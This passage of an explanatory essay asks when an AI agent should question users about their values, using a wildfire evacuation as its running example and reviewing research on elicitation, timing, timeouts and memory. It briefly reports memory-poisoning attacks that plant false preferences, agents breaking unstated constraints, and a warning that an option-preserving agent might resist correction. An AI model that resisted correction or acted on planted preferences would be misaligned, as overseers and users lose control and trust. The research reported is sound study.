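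Planning a sequence also takes computing time, but the agent can do most of it in advance. For a small problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation on a 2002 computer and then chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. An evacuation agent could prepare its questions before the fire season. Someone would need to check them, because Boutilier reports that his program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

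### Deciding without a prior

An agent that is new to a family's phone may have no good prior. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose an action without one. They define regret as what a person loses because the program didn't choose the best action for them:

regret = utility of the person's best action − utility of the chosen action

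For each action, the program finds the largest regret any possible set of preferences could produce. It then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. For the family, the largest regret is 10 for leaving and 40 for loading, so the agent advises leaving.

Minimizing the largest regret protects people from the worst mistake, but it ignores how likely that mistake is. An agent that follows this rule keeps saying "leave" even when it is 99% sure that the family puts its horses first, while an agent that minimizes expected loss switches to loading above 80%. The first agent can't use the fact that the family turned back for its horses last time, unless that completely rules out a people-first family. It also needs the figures of 10 and 40, so somebody still has to compare the two losses.

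Choosing good questions is harder without probabilities. Wang and Boutilier first tried judging each question by its least helpful answer. In simulated auctions, no remaining question counted as useful under that rule after at most five had been asked, and the average loss was still 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best rule assumed that all remaining preferences were equally likely and averaged over the answers. It brought the average loss below 0.1 within five questions, though it took about 20 to guarantee a loss that small. In a flight-planning test where the program had a reasonable prior, the loss reached zero within four questions in every run. With this method, a bad prior can't weaken the guarantee, but it can lead to more questions, which is acceptable for a holiday booking but not for a family with time to answer only once.

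### Writing a ten-second question

An open question such as "What matters most to you right now?" can reveal something the agent hadn't considered, like a grandmother who lives next door, but the family has to compose a reply and the agent has to interpret it. A rating or a forced choice needs only a tap. With ratings, people can score everything highly, which hides the trade-off. A forced choice shows which side of the trade-off someone favors, but not how strongly, and it leaves out any option the agent forgot. The experiments described here counted questions, not seconds, so how much time a tap would save in a real evacuation is a guess.

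For a family with a few minutes left, a forced choice usually seems best. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people's use of language models, provides a useful template. Its questions about preferences each offered two options, and each option came with a benefit and a downside. Neither was the correct answer. For the wildfire, a good ten-second question would be:

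"Loading the horses adds about a 1-in-100 chance that the fire traps you. If you leave now, the horses may die. Load or leave?"

It has 24 words, which takes about six seconds to read at an ordinary speed. It states the size of the danger, and each answer leads to different advice. A bad question for the same family would be:

"On a scale of 1 to 10, how important is your family's safety? And how important are your animals?"

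Asking a family to rate the importance of its own safety takes about as long as asking whether it would accept a small danger to save its horses. But even a family that puts its horses first would probably rate its own safety a 10, so the agent would learn almost nothing about whether the family would accept that danger.

Questions that use abstract words can also get misleading answers. *LKValues* (2026) piloted a survey of values in Sri Lanka and found that many people rated "political freedom" as not very important, but supported the same idea more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. The paper suggests that they may not have known the term, rather than rejected the value. "Do you prioritize autonomy over survival?" could get a misleading answer for the same reason, even from someone who has a firm view about their horses.

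### Letting a language model choose

The older programs need people to list the possible outcomes and collect preferences beforehand. A language model can estimate what a new user might want and write the questions itself. An early example is *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. In January 2026, Dong and colleagues combined this ability with the value-of-information calculation.

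In this method, the model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. It writes a few questions with fixed answers, five at a time in the guessing games, and predicts how each possible user would reply. It then adds each imagined reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again. From these estimates, the program calculates each question's value of information minus a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

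Two of the study's four tasks were factual guessing games about animals and diseases. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the study's method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best version of a rule that asks until the model is confident enough. These totals are for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. The method got 76% of the animals and 78% of the diseases right, while the confidence rule got 59% and 65%. An agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the disease scored slightly higher than the method, with 14.40, but when the penalty rose to 0.05, it scored 6.00 and the method scored about 9.1.

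The flight task tested preferences. The model saw five of a user's past choices between flights that differed in eight ways, such as price and number of stops, and had to pick the flight the user would want next. GPT-4.1 earned a reward of 0.17 without asking any questions. With the new method, it earned 0.36 and asked 1.5 questions on average, while a fixed routine needed four questions to reach the same reward. In the shopping task, the researchers removed information such as size from a request, so the questions mostly recovered missing task details. The score for the chosen product rose from 0.54 with no questions to 0.63 with about three.

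The reported count of 18 successes in 20 conditions looks slightly generous, because the paper's tables include five settings in which an alternative scored higher, three of them by small margins. The method is still useful, because a designer has to tune the alternatives separately for each task and penalty, and nobody can do that in advance for a particular fire.

The method makes several simplifications that would matter in an emergency. It has no deadline and penalizes every question equally, so the third question adds no more penalty than the first, even if waiting for the third answer would keep the family there until the road closes. The penalty also leaves out the time the model spends working through possible replies, which could take longer than reading the question. Fixed answers make the calculation possible but exclude a reply like "My sister already has the horses." Because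 the method looks only one question ahead, it would also miss the sequence in Boutilier's example.

### People with unusual preferences

An agent can have a perfectly accurate prior and still serve some people badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a generative AI tool that can either ask about a user's preferences or guess them. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals depart from their group's taste on each preference with probability p. The tool asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong:

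user's benefit = n − k − B

Asking a question is therefore as bad for the tool as one wrong guess. When the groups are equal in size and p is low, one question can be worthwhile because the answer reveals the user's group and most of their other preferences. The tool does best by asking nothing when p is close to one half, because one answer then reveals little about the other preferences.

The main risk in this model is to small groups. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group, everyone shares their own group's tastes, and each user has eight preferences. If the tool always guesses the majority's tastes, it makes 0.8 mistakes per user on average. One question would eliminate every mistake, but asking it counts as much as one mistake, so the tool never asks. All the mistakes then fall on the minority, who get the wrong result on all eight preferences. Similarly, the agent in the horse example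 never asked because it expected only one family in five to take a risk for its horses. Even if that estimate is right, its advice to leave is wrong for every family in that fifth.

The researchers then gave more weight to the people whom the tool serves worst, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and a penalty of 0.3 per question. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a stronger one, to all ten. But in the mathematical model, where each question subtracts a full point, the best number eventually falls back to zero as aversion to inequality increases.

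In this study, the drawback of asking a question is the effort of answering it. In a fire, every extra question also endangers the families who would have left anyway. Fairness to horse owners is therefore a weaker reason to ask than fairness to people with unusual tastes in sushi. Advice that covers both preferences, such as "Leave now, unless you would risk your lives for the horses," protects the minority with much less delay.

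### Does knowing someone's values improve the advice?

Even a perfect answer helps only if the agent can use it to give better advice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) partly tested whether language models can do this. The study used 152 profiles from people who had completed a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as security and achievement. Language models gave advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict, and the researchers measured how closely the emphasis in each reply correlated with the person's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

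| What Llama-3.1-8B knew about the person | Correlation with their ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| Values selected for the dilemma | 0.37 |

For the last row, the researchers gave the model the person's two most important relevant values and up to two less important ones. This worked better than providing the whole profile, which supports asking about the conflict at hand rather than someone's values in general. The demographic result is a reason not to guess what a family wants from their demographics. Additional training raised the correlation to 0.52, but an automated judge rated the reasoning in those replies lower.

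The study measured which values the replies expressed, mostly with another language model as the judge, so it doesn't show that the advice was better for the person. When human readers compared replies with and without the selected values, they saw the intended values only slightly more strongly in the replies with them, at 4.62 versus 4.44 on a six-point scale.

People also care about more than whether an adviser agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers. The researchers used each person's questionnaire answers to infer which decision and reasons fitted their values. One adviser matched both, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants said they would consult the adviser that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both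 31%, and the one that matched only the decision 29%. They may have wanted a different view from someone who cared about the same things, but the study can't confirm that. The preference faded when they chose advisers for new tasks.

For the family, this suggests giving a reason that a horse owner would recognize, such as "Leave now, so you can tell the rescue team where the horses are." The reason has to be true, because advice that fits a person's values is also likely to be more persuasive, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn. But participants in the adviser study weren't in a hurry, and a frightened family may have no use for an adviser that shares its reasons but recommends the opposite of what it wants.

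The same participants were more cautious when the advisers had more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message, and 38% of choices about who should act for them. The choices were hypothetical, but the advisers were the same throughout, so participants often would not let an adviser act for them even when it matched their values well. If the family says it would take a risk for the horses, the agent can base its recommendation on that, but it still has to ask before giving the neighbor the gate code.

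## When should the question come, and can the agent keep working while it waits?

A real family would keep getting ready while waiting to hear from the agent, perhaps by putting shoes on the children. The example so far has assumed that they stand still. If the agent asks while they are getting ready, waiting for the answer may not delay them, but a question asked after they have driven off without the trailer is useless.

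### How an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* offers a simple model of why late answers help less. As an agent works, some of its steps depend on information it doesn't have. The researchers call the share of such steps, out of all those taken so far, the agent's commitment, C(t). An answer at time t is then worth at most what the agent can still recover:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

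The family would find the keys and dress the children whatever it thinks of its horses, so these steps leave commitment at zero. If the family has taken six steps and two of them assumed it would abandon the horses, commitment is one third, and an answer worth 7 at the start is now worth at most 4.7. Counting steps is crude because a single step can rule out every alternative. Once the family has passed a roadblock that lets traffic out but not in, it can't return for the horses, so the answer is worth nothing, however few steps the family has taken.

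To measure the loss, the researchers took 84 task variants from three benchmarks, each with some information removed, and ran them over 6,000 times with four models from late 2025. The models couldn't ask for help, but a message beginning "By the way" gave them the missing information between 10% and 90% of the way through the task. The table shows how often a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

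| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Inputs, tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Inputs, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
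| Constraints, code repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it at 70% didn't raise it. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet and wanted CSV. Without more detail, the models produced JSON, a format for programs. By the halfway point, two of three models had to discard three to five steps and start again. Information about inputs, such as which database table to use, helped less but still had a small benefit until about halfway, probably because an agent can find the right table by looking around.

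In code repair, every late answer still helped, even at 90%, so the figures don't support the researchers' claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The clearest case of a late answer doing harm is inputs at 90% in the tool-use tasks. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A safer reading is that lateness matters most when the work is hard to redo. It would matter more to a family that can't go back for its horses once the road has closed than to an agent that can easily rewrite code.

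The researchers also recorded when models chose to ask. They ran 300 sessions of simulated office work with three of the models. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are far too late for a question about the goal, judging by the tool-use tasks. But supplying the goal at any point had made almost no difference to success in the office tasks, so these sessions can't show how much the lateness mattered. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less.

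### Is a value more like a goal or a limit?

All of this evidence is about missing task details, such as a file format or a date range, and not about how people rank the things they care about. To apply it to the family, we have to decide which kind of missing detail a value is most like.

The user's values are least like an input. An agent can find the right database table by trying a few, but exploring the house won't reveal whether the family would risk their lives for the horses.

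The user's ranking of values is often like a goal, because the whole plan depends on it. If the father says "Help us deal with this fire", the agent should ask how the family ranks the horses against safety before the plan for a family that puts horses first diverges from the plan for one that puts safety first. The agent doesn't have to ask at the very first step. In the office tasks, none of the work done by the 10% point was wasted, because opening a browser and finding the right page are the same for almost any goal.

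But suppose he says "Get us out by the fastest route." The agent can do exactly that and still sacrifice something he would have protected, even though the instruction sounds complete. The missing value works like an unstated constraint, and newer evidence suggests that this is the more dangerous case. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and context. The constraints included access rules, approval rules and requirements to preserve something. When the instructions omitted the goal, agents completed only 14% of tasks. When they omitted a constraint, agents completed 78%, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the unstated rule every time they completed a task.

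An agent tends to notice when its instructions lack a goal, but it usually carries on when they lack a constraint. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had then performed as well as it did with full information. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints, largely because agents so rarely asked about constraints. So an agent can't rely on getting stuck to prompt it to ask about values. Before any step that is hard to undo, it should check what that step would sacrifice, even if the instructions look complete.

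### Asking without stopping

In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent waiting for an answer can work on steps that don't depend on it. It can also keep searching old records, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

Consider an agent with no independent work left. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all, so the agent should eventually give up. After it has asked, another search is worthwhile in a period when the person is unavailable only if

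chance of success × (effort of answering + delay penalty ÷ chance the person is available) > cost of a search

The bracketed term is the person's effort plus the expected wait for them, both of which a successful search saves. In one of the paper's examples, the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The person is available in half of all periods. The penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay, and 1 for having the person answer. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has only about a 2% chance, and the agent should stop searching.

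A second threshold, the number of failed searches before the agent should ask, depends on how much the interruption itself bothers the person. With an interruption penalty of up to 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. With a penalty of 3, it should ask after one failed search, and with a penalty of 8, after three.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask its question early. An agent with nothing else to do would be idle while it waited for an answer, so it may as well search first. If it has other work, it can keep working while the person answers, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In their example, adding one unit of work makes asking first the best move and raises, from 50% to 75%, the chance that the person has to answer. Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect, because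 an agent can then ask early without giving up on the search. So asking more often isn't necessarily a bad use of people's attention.

For the family, this means the agent should ask about the horses while everyone is finding their shoes. It can search last year's messages for clues at the same time.

### One person, several agents

The mother may be hearing from more than one agent. One is planning the evacuation, another controls the sprinklers, and a third has a question about Monday's flight. She won't always get the best order by having each agent rate the urgency of its own question and answering the highest-rated one first. Wang and colleagues show that this is true of any such rating, because the best order depends on which other questions are waiting.

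The example has three tasks. Task A is urgent, with a delay penalty of 4 per period, but one search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. For Task B, the penalty is 1 and the chance is 10%. Task C has a penalty of 0.5, and only the person can answer it. The table gives the expected total cost.

| Questions waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
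| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the more urgent question. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to answer C. Questions about values are usually more like B and C, since records seldom settle them. So a mother with time for one reply may do better to answer a question about the horses than a more urgent one about the road, if the agent asking about the road can probably look up the answer.

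Calculating the best order takes too long when there are many tasks. The researchers' shortcut solves each task alone and each pair together, then uses the difference to estimate the loss added when two tasks share one person. They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its average loss was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than the losses from three common rules: always ask, ask in random order, and search once before asking.

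They also tried it with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time, again a task detail. When searching was expensive and the scripted human was available a quarter of the time, the shortcut saved 11% on average compared with a policy that ignored the queue, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when searching was still expensive but the human was always available. Coordination is therefore most useful when people are hard to reach, as they often are in an emergency.

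The model is poorly suited to emergencies because its agents never act on a guess. An agent that can't find the answer has to wait for the person, however long that takes.

### Keeping the trailer

Suppose a neighbor wants to borrow the family's trailer for his own animals. Once the trailer is gone, nobody can load the family's horses. Using the earlier figures, loading the horses has an average value of −5 compared with leaving them, so an agent that looks only at averages would lend the trailer.

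Economists identified the mistake in this reasoning while studying land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that nobody can reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again later, after learning more about the benefits. Developing now removes the later choice. If the planner replaces the uncertain benefits with their average, as Fisher admits to having done himself, the value of that later choice disappears from the calculation. The missing amount is

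option value = average of (best choice once the facts are known) − best choice on average

This has the same form as the value of information, but the planner gets it only by keeping the land undeveloped. For the trailer, the first term is 7, the value of a perfect answer in the earlier example, and the second is 0, because leaving is the best choice on average. Keeping the trailer until a perfect answer arrives is therefore worth 7. With an 80% chance of a reply and 10% of replies wrong, keeping it is worth about 4.1. The agent should therefore keep the trailer for now if lending it immediately would do 3 units of good, but lend it if that would do 5.

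An agent gains nothing by keeping an option open if no answer is coming. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, says the argument for keeping options open depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It also points out that acting and waiting can both be irreversible. For example, if the family keeps the trailer while it waits, it may lose the time it needed to get out.

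*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies similar reasoning to an agent that will learn what its user wants at some unknown later time. If the chance of finding out is the same at every step, call it r, the agent should judge each situation it could bring about by

(1 − r) × average benefit now + r × average of the best it could do from there once it knows

When an answer is likely soon, the agent should mostly prepare for several possible answers. When an answer may never come, r is close to zero and the agent should act on its prior. The thesis also warns that an agent trying to preserve its own options might stop people from correcting it. In the fire, the agent should instead protect the family's options, including their option to ignore it.

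### What happens if nobody replies?

A timeout is the longest the agent will wait for an answer before it turns to its default. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows how much the timeout and the default matter. It describes software assistants that managed meetings for the researchers' own group. At first, an assistant that wasn't sure whether its user would attend a meeting asked and then waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute timeout, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then timed out and wrongly canceled the group's weekly meeting.

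Five minutes was too short a wait for some replies. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether they would give a talk. Canceling the meeting by default was also too drastic. Postponing it by 15 minutes would have been much less risky and given the user longer to answer. Postponing can also go wrong, as when one assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

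Scerri and colleagues then worked out that an agent should stop waiting when the expected loss from more waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If each minute does the same harm and brings the same chance of a reply, the agent needs no timeout, because waiting looks as good after an hour as it did at the start. A timeout makes sense when the harm speeds up or a reply becomes less likely, and in a fire both can happen. They also found that, in a typical version of their model, buying time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. Extra time makes little difference if the person is very likely to answer soon anyway or very unlikely to answer at all.

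Going ahead without an answer often does less harm than one might expect. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed details and preferences only when asked. Agents that had to proceed after one to three questions still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The preferences concerned things like package size and price, so a wrong guess did far less harm than it could in a fire.

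An agent can also state its assumptions and keep working. An older version of OpenAI's Model Spec, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), recommended this over asking trivial questions, but told models to take more care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

### A three-minute timeout

The family's case shows how these parts combine. The family is still 70% likely to be horses-first, the losses are still 10 and 40, and 10% of answers are wrong. Each minute of delay in the fast fire adds a loss of 2. The family has two adults. Getting the children into the truck takes three minutes whatever the family decides, and hitching the trailer takes two. Towing it empty slows the escape, which adds a loss of 1.5. Somebody replies after one minute in 60% of cases and after three minutes in another 20%.

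The agent asks at once, waits up to three minutes, and defaults to "leave now" if no answer comes. The table compares what the family could do while the agent waits. Skipping the question and advising the family to leave would score zero.

| While waiting for a reply | Gain from the answer | Loss from waiting | Loss from the trailer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 4.08 | 3.60 | 2.11 | −1.63 |
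| The adults get the children into the truck | 4.08 | 0 | 2.11 | +1.97 |
| One adult does that and the other hitches the trailer | 4.08 | 0 | 0.71 | +3.37 |

The question and the fire are the same in every row of the table. Asking helps if everyone uses the wait for something they had to do anyway, but does harm if they all stop until the question is answered. Hitching the trailer early helps further. If the family waits for its own answer before hitching, it loses two more minutes whenever the answer is "load", which is 53% of the time. Hitching straight away means towing an empty trailer the other 47% of the time, but that is a smaller loss.

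After three minutes the truck is ready, and any further waiting only delays departure. An answer would then be worth about 6, so the agent should wait another minute only if the chance of a reply in that minute is above roughly one in three. Otherwise it should say "leave now".

### When a provisional action takes sides

Two adults can hitch the trailer without delaying anyone, but a mother alone with the children can't, so for her it isn't a neutral first step. If she hitches it first, the family leaves two minutes later whatever she answers, and the net value falls from +3.37 to −0.63. If she is people-first, she loses 5.5 to keep open an option she would never have used. By telling her to start with the trailer, the agent would already be accepting some danger for the sake of the horses, which is what it meant to ask her about. It should tell her to put the children in the truck and answer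 on the way.

A provisional action can also change the default unintentionally. Before the trailer is hitched, leaving has an expected loss of 7 and loading has one of 12. Hitching it raises the expected loss from leaving to 8.5, so leaving is still the better default. But if towing an empty trailer added more than 5 to the loss from leaving, perhaps on a steep dirt road, loading would become the default. A family that never replied would then get the opposite advice because of a step that wasn't supposed to commit them to either option.

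To catch this, the agent can work out how much each kind of family it thinks possible would lose from the step, instead of how much the average family would lose. If even the family that likes the step least would lose very little, the agent can go ahead. If any kind would lose a lot, the agent should ask a separate question about the step or take a smaller one instead.

Sometimes there is an obvious smaller step the agent can take while it waits. Suppose it wants to send the family's live location to a rescue team but doesn't know whether they would mind. This would be harmless for most families, but it could be a disaster for a mother hiding from a violent ex-husband who volunteers with that team, and the agent can't take the information back. It can write the message, ask her, and send it only if she agrees. But if she doesn't reply and the truck stops moving, the agent still has to choose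 between holding the message to protect her privacy and sending it for her safety.

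## How far can an agent trust a rushed answer, an earlier instruction or a prediction?

The mother in the truck may answer the agent in two seconds without much thought, or she may not answer at all. The agent could then use an instruction she typed into the app last spring, phone her sister, or predict her reply from years of messages. Any of these could be wrong, and they tend to go wrong in different ways.

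Most of the evidence on the reliability of rushed answers, earlier instructions and predictions comes from medicine, because doctors regularly need to know what an unconscious patient would want. The studies usually measured treatment choices, such as whether someone would accept resuscitation. These choices reflect a person's beliefs about their chances as well as their values, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about value questions.

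### Rushed answers

In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig gave people dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Some had to answer quickly, and others had time to deliberate. When the killing meant doing something severe to an innocent person, those who answered quickly were more likely to reject it. In milder dilemmas, speed made no clear difference.

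*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) found that neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed people's moral judgments or how they gave to charity. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States responded to four similar moral dilemmas and made four decisions about giving money to charity.

The larger study makes it unlikely that haste pushes everyone's values strongly in one direction. But both studies compared groups, and a group average can hide a lot of individual error. If haste switches ten people from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the average stays the same, even though twenty people gave an answer they wouldn't have given with more time. An agent asking one family needs to know how often that happens, and it can't learn this from these experiments.

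Choices about risk may be more predictable. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann had people choose between gambles for money. Time pressure didn't change how much risk people took when they could only win, but it made them more cautious when they could only lose. In the fire, the family can only lose. If the result carries over from small sums of money, a rushed horses-first family will sometimes say "leave" when it would have said "load" after an hour's thought. This cautious mistake does less damage than the reckless one. With the losses used so far, the horses-first family loses 10 by wrongly saying "leave", while a people-first family that wrongly says "load" loses 40.

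All of this assumes that the family has a true preference that a slower answer would reveal, which many psychologists doubt. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out what they prefer when asked, and that how they are asked affects the result. For example, a mother who would refuse "a 1-in-100 chance of being trapped" might accept "a 99% chance of getting out with the horses".

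If that is right, she also constructs her considered answer, only with more time and information. Her answers needn't be arbitrary, though. Someone who has already turned back for her horses once has less to work out than someone who has never thought about it. But the agent shouldn't treat a number from one hurried question as a measurement of something fixed. It would be sensible for designers to test several wordings beforehand to see whether the answers differ.

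The agent can also change the user's answer by discussing the choice first. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults advised people on three dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each. Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

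The chats still moved people's priorities away from social values and towards personal ones, mainly achievement and power. Compared with people who read the text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict who shifted, so an agent can't assume that a user who seems unimpressed is unaffected.

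The participants in that study were not in a hurry, and the dilemmas were other people's. But an emergency decision takes effect immediately, so even a temporary shift can do harm. This is another reason to ask a short question with fixed wording instead of having a conversation about priorities.

### Earlier instructions

An advance instruction is a preference recorded before the emergency, when the person had time to think. The medical version, an advance directive, sets out which treatments someone would accept if they could no longer decide. Most US adults don't have one. Yadav and colleagues (2017) pooled 150 studies in *Approximately One in Three US Adults Completes Any Type of Advance Directive for End-of-Life Care* and found that 36.7% had completed one.

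People who have an advance directive may not benefit from it. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, report that clinicians often can't access forms completed elsewhere, and that many people don't know they can update theirs. Directives also don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, note that directives omit many of the decisions that come up as dementia progresses.

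Even a clear instruction may also be out of date, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences, which found that most patients' wishes stayed the same over time but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

An instruction that records a trade-off will probably stay useful for longer than one that names an action. "Leave the horses if there's a fire" doesn't help the family with a fire that is still three hours away. "We'd accept a 1-in-100 danger for the horses, but not 1 in 20" covers fires they never imagined, provided the agent can estimate the danger. If there's time, the agent can ask, "In April you said you'd accept a 1-in-100 danger for the horses. Is that still right?" This is easier to answer than a fresh question, although a frightened person may say yes to get the question over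 with.

### What the agent remembers

An agent that has been on the family's phone for a year will have stored preferences that the family never gave it as instructions. It may have inferred some from a joke or an unusual day. Someone else may have planted others. If the agent reads "This family always puts its animals first" in a neighbor's email, it may save that as a fact about its user.

A genuine change of mind and a planted preference can look identical, since both contradict what the agent believed before. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that tells them apart using only the source of a statement and the time since the agent last had support for its old belief:

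planted preferences accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Both terms on the left are rates. δ measures how different the attacker's statements look from genuine ones, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If an attacker can imitate genuine statements perfectly (δ = 0), a rule that rejects 30% of genuine statements must accept at least 70% of the attacker's.

Their own system also uses the user's conversation history and asks the user when its uncertainty is too high. They tested it on 480 simulated episodes, mostly involving preferences about how an assistant should work, such as how much technical detail to give.

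| How the agent treats new statements | Genuine changes followed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the full history | 73.4% | 42.6% |
| Favors recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Trusts only approved sources | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

An attacker who adapted to CAPTURE raised its figure to 24.7%. About half of the successful attacks in the main test used text the user had pasted into the conversation, so even a statement that seems to come from the mother may contain someone else's words.

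Systems like this also have trouble with preferences that rarely come up. CAPTURE gives less weight to a belief the longer it goes without support. At the rate it uses for stable preferences, a belief loses half its weight in about 70 days and more than 97% in a year. That rate suits a preference about writing style, which comes up every week. But a family may not mention wildfires from one summer to the next, even if its preferences haven't changed. An agent should store emergency preferences separately and ask the family to confirm them before each fire season.

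### Someone who knows the person

If the mother can't answer, her sister might act as a surrogate. In most US states, when an incapacitated patient hasn't chosen a surrogate, the law directs doctors to the next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in invented medical scenarios, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies used 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right in about 68% of the 19,526 paired responses.

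That figure measures agreement about hypothetical treatments, mostly life-saving ones, while the patient could still answer. It doesn't show whether surrogates know what a patient who has lost capacity wants, which nobody can check. It also doesn't show what surrogates would decide in a real hospital, where stress might make them less accurate or they might knowingly override the patient's wishes. And it includes lucky guesses. A coin toss would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and someone who always guessed the most popular answer would do better.

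Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of roughly that kind. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare it with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On average, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a rule that used no information about the individual. But the rule is wrong about everyone with a minority view, while a relative might know that the patient holds one.

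Accuracy also varies widely around the average. In the studies of dementia planning that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of only 14 pairs, led by Volandes, surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia were right 100% of the time, while those who only heard a description were right 33% of the time.

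One study in that review, led by Whitlatch, asked about values directly. It compared what 267 people with cognitive impairment considered important with what their surrogates thought was important to them. Surrogates usually knew which values mattered, but they underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 items and judged it correctly for only a third of the items. The sister may likewise know that the mother loves her horses without knowing how much danger she would accept for them.

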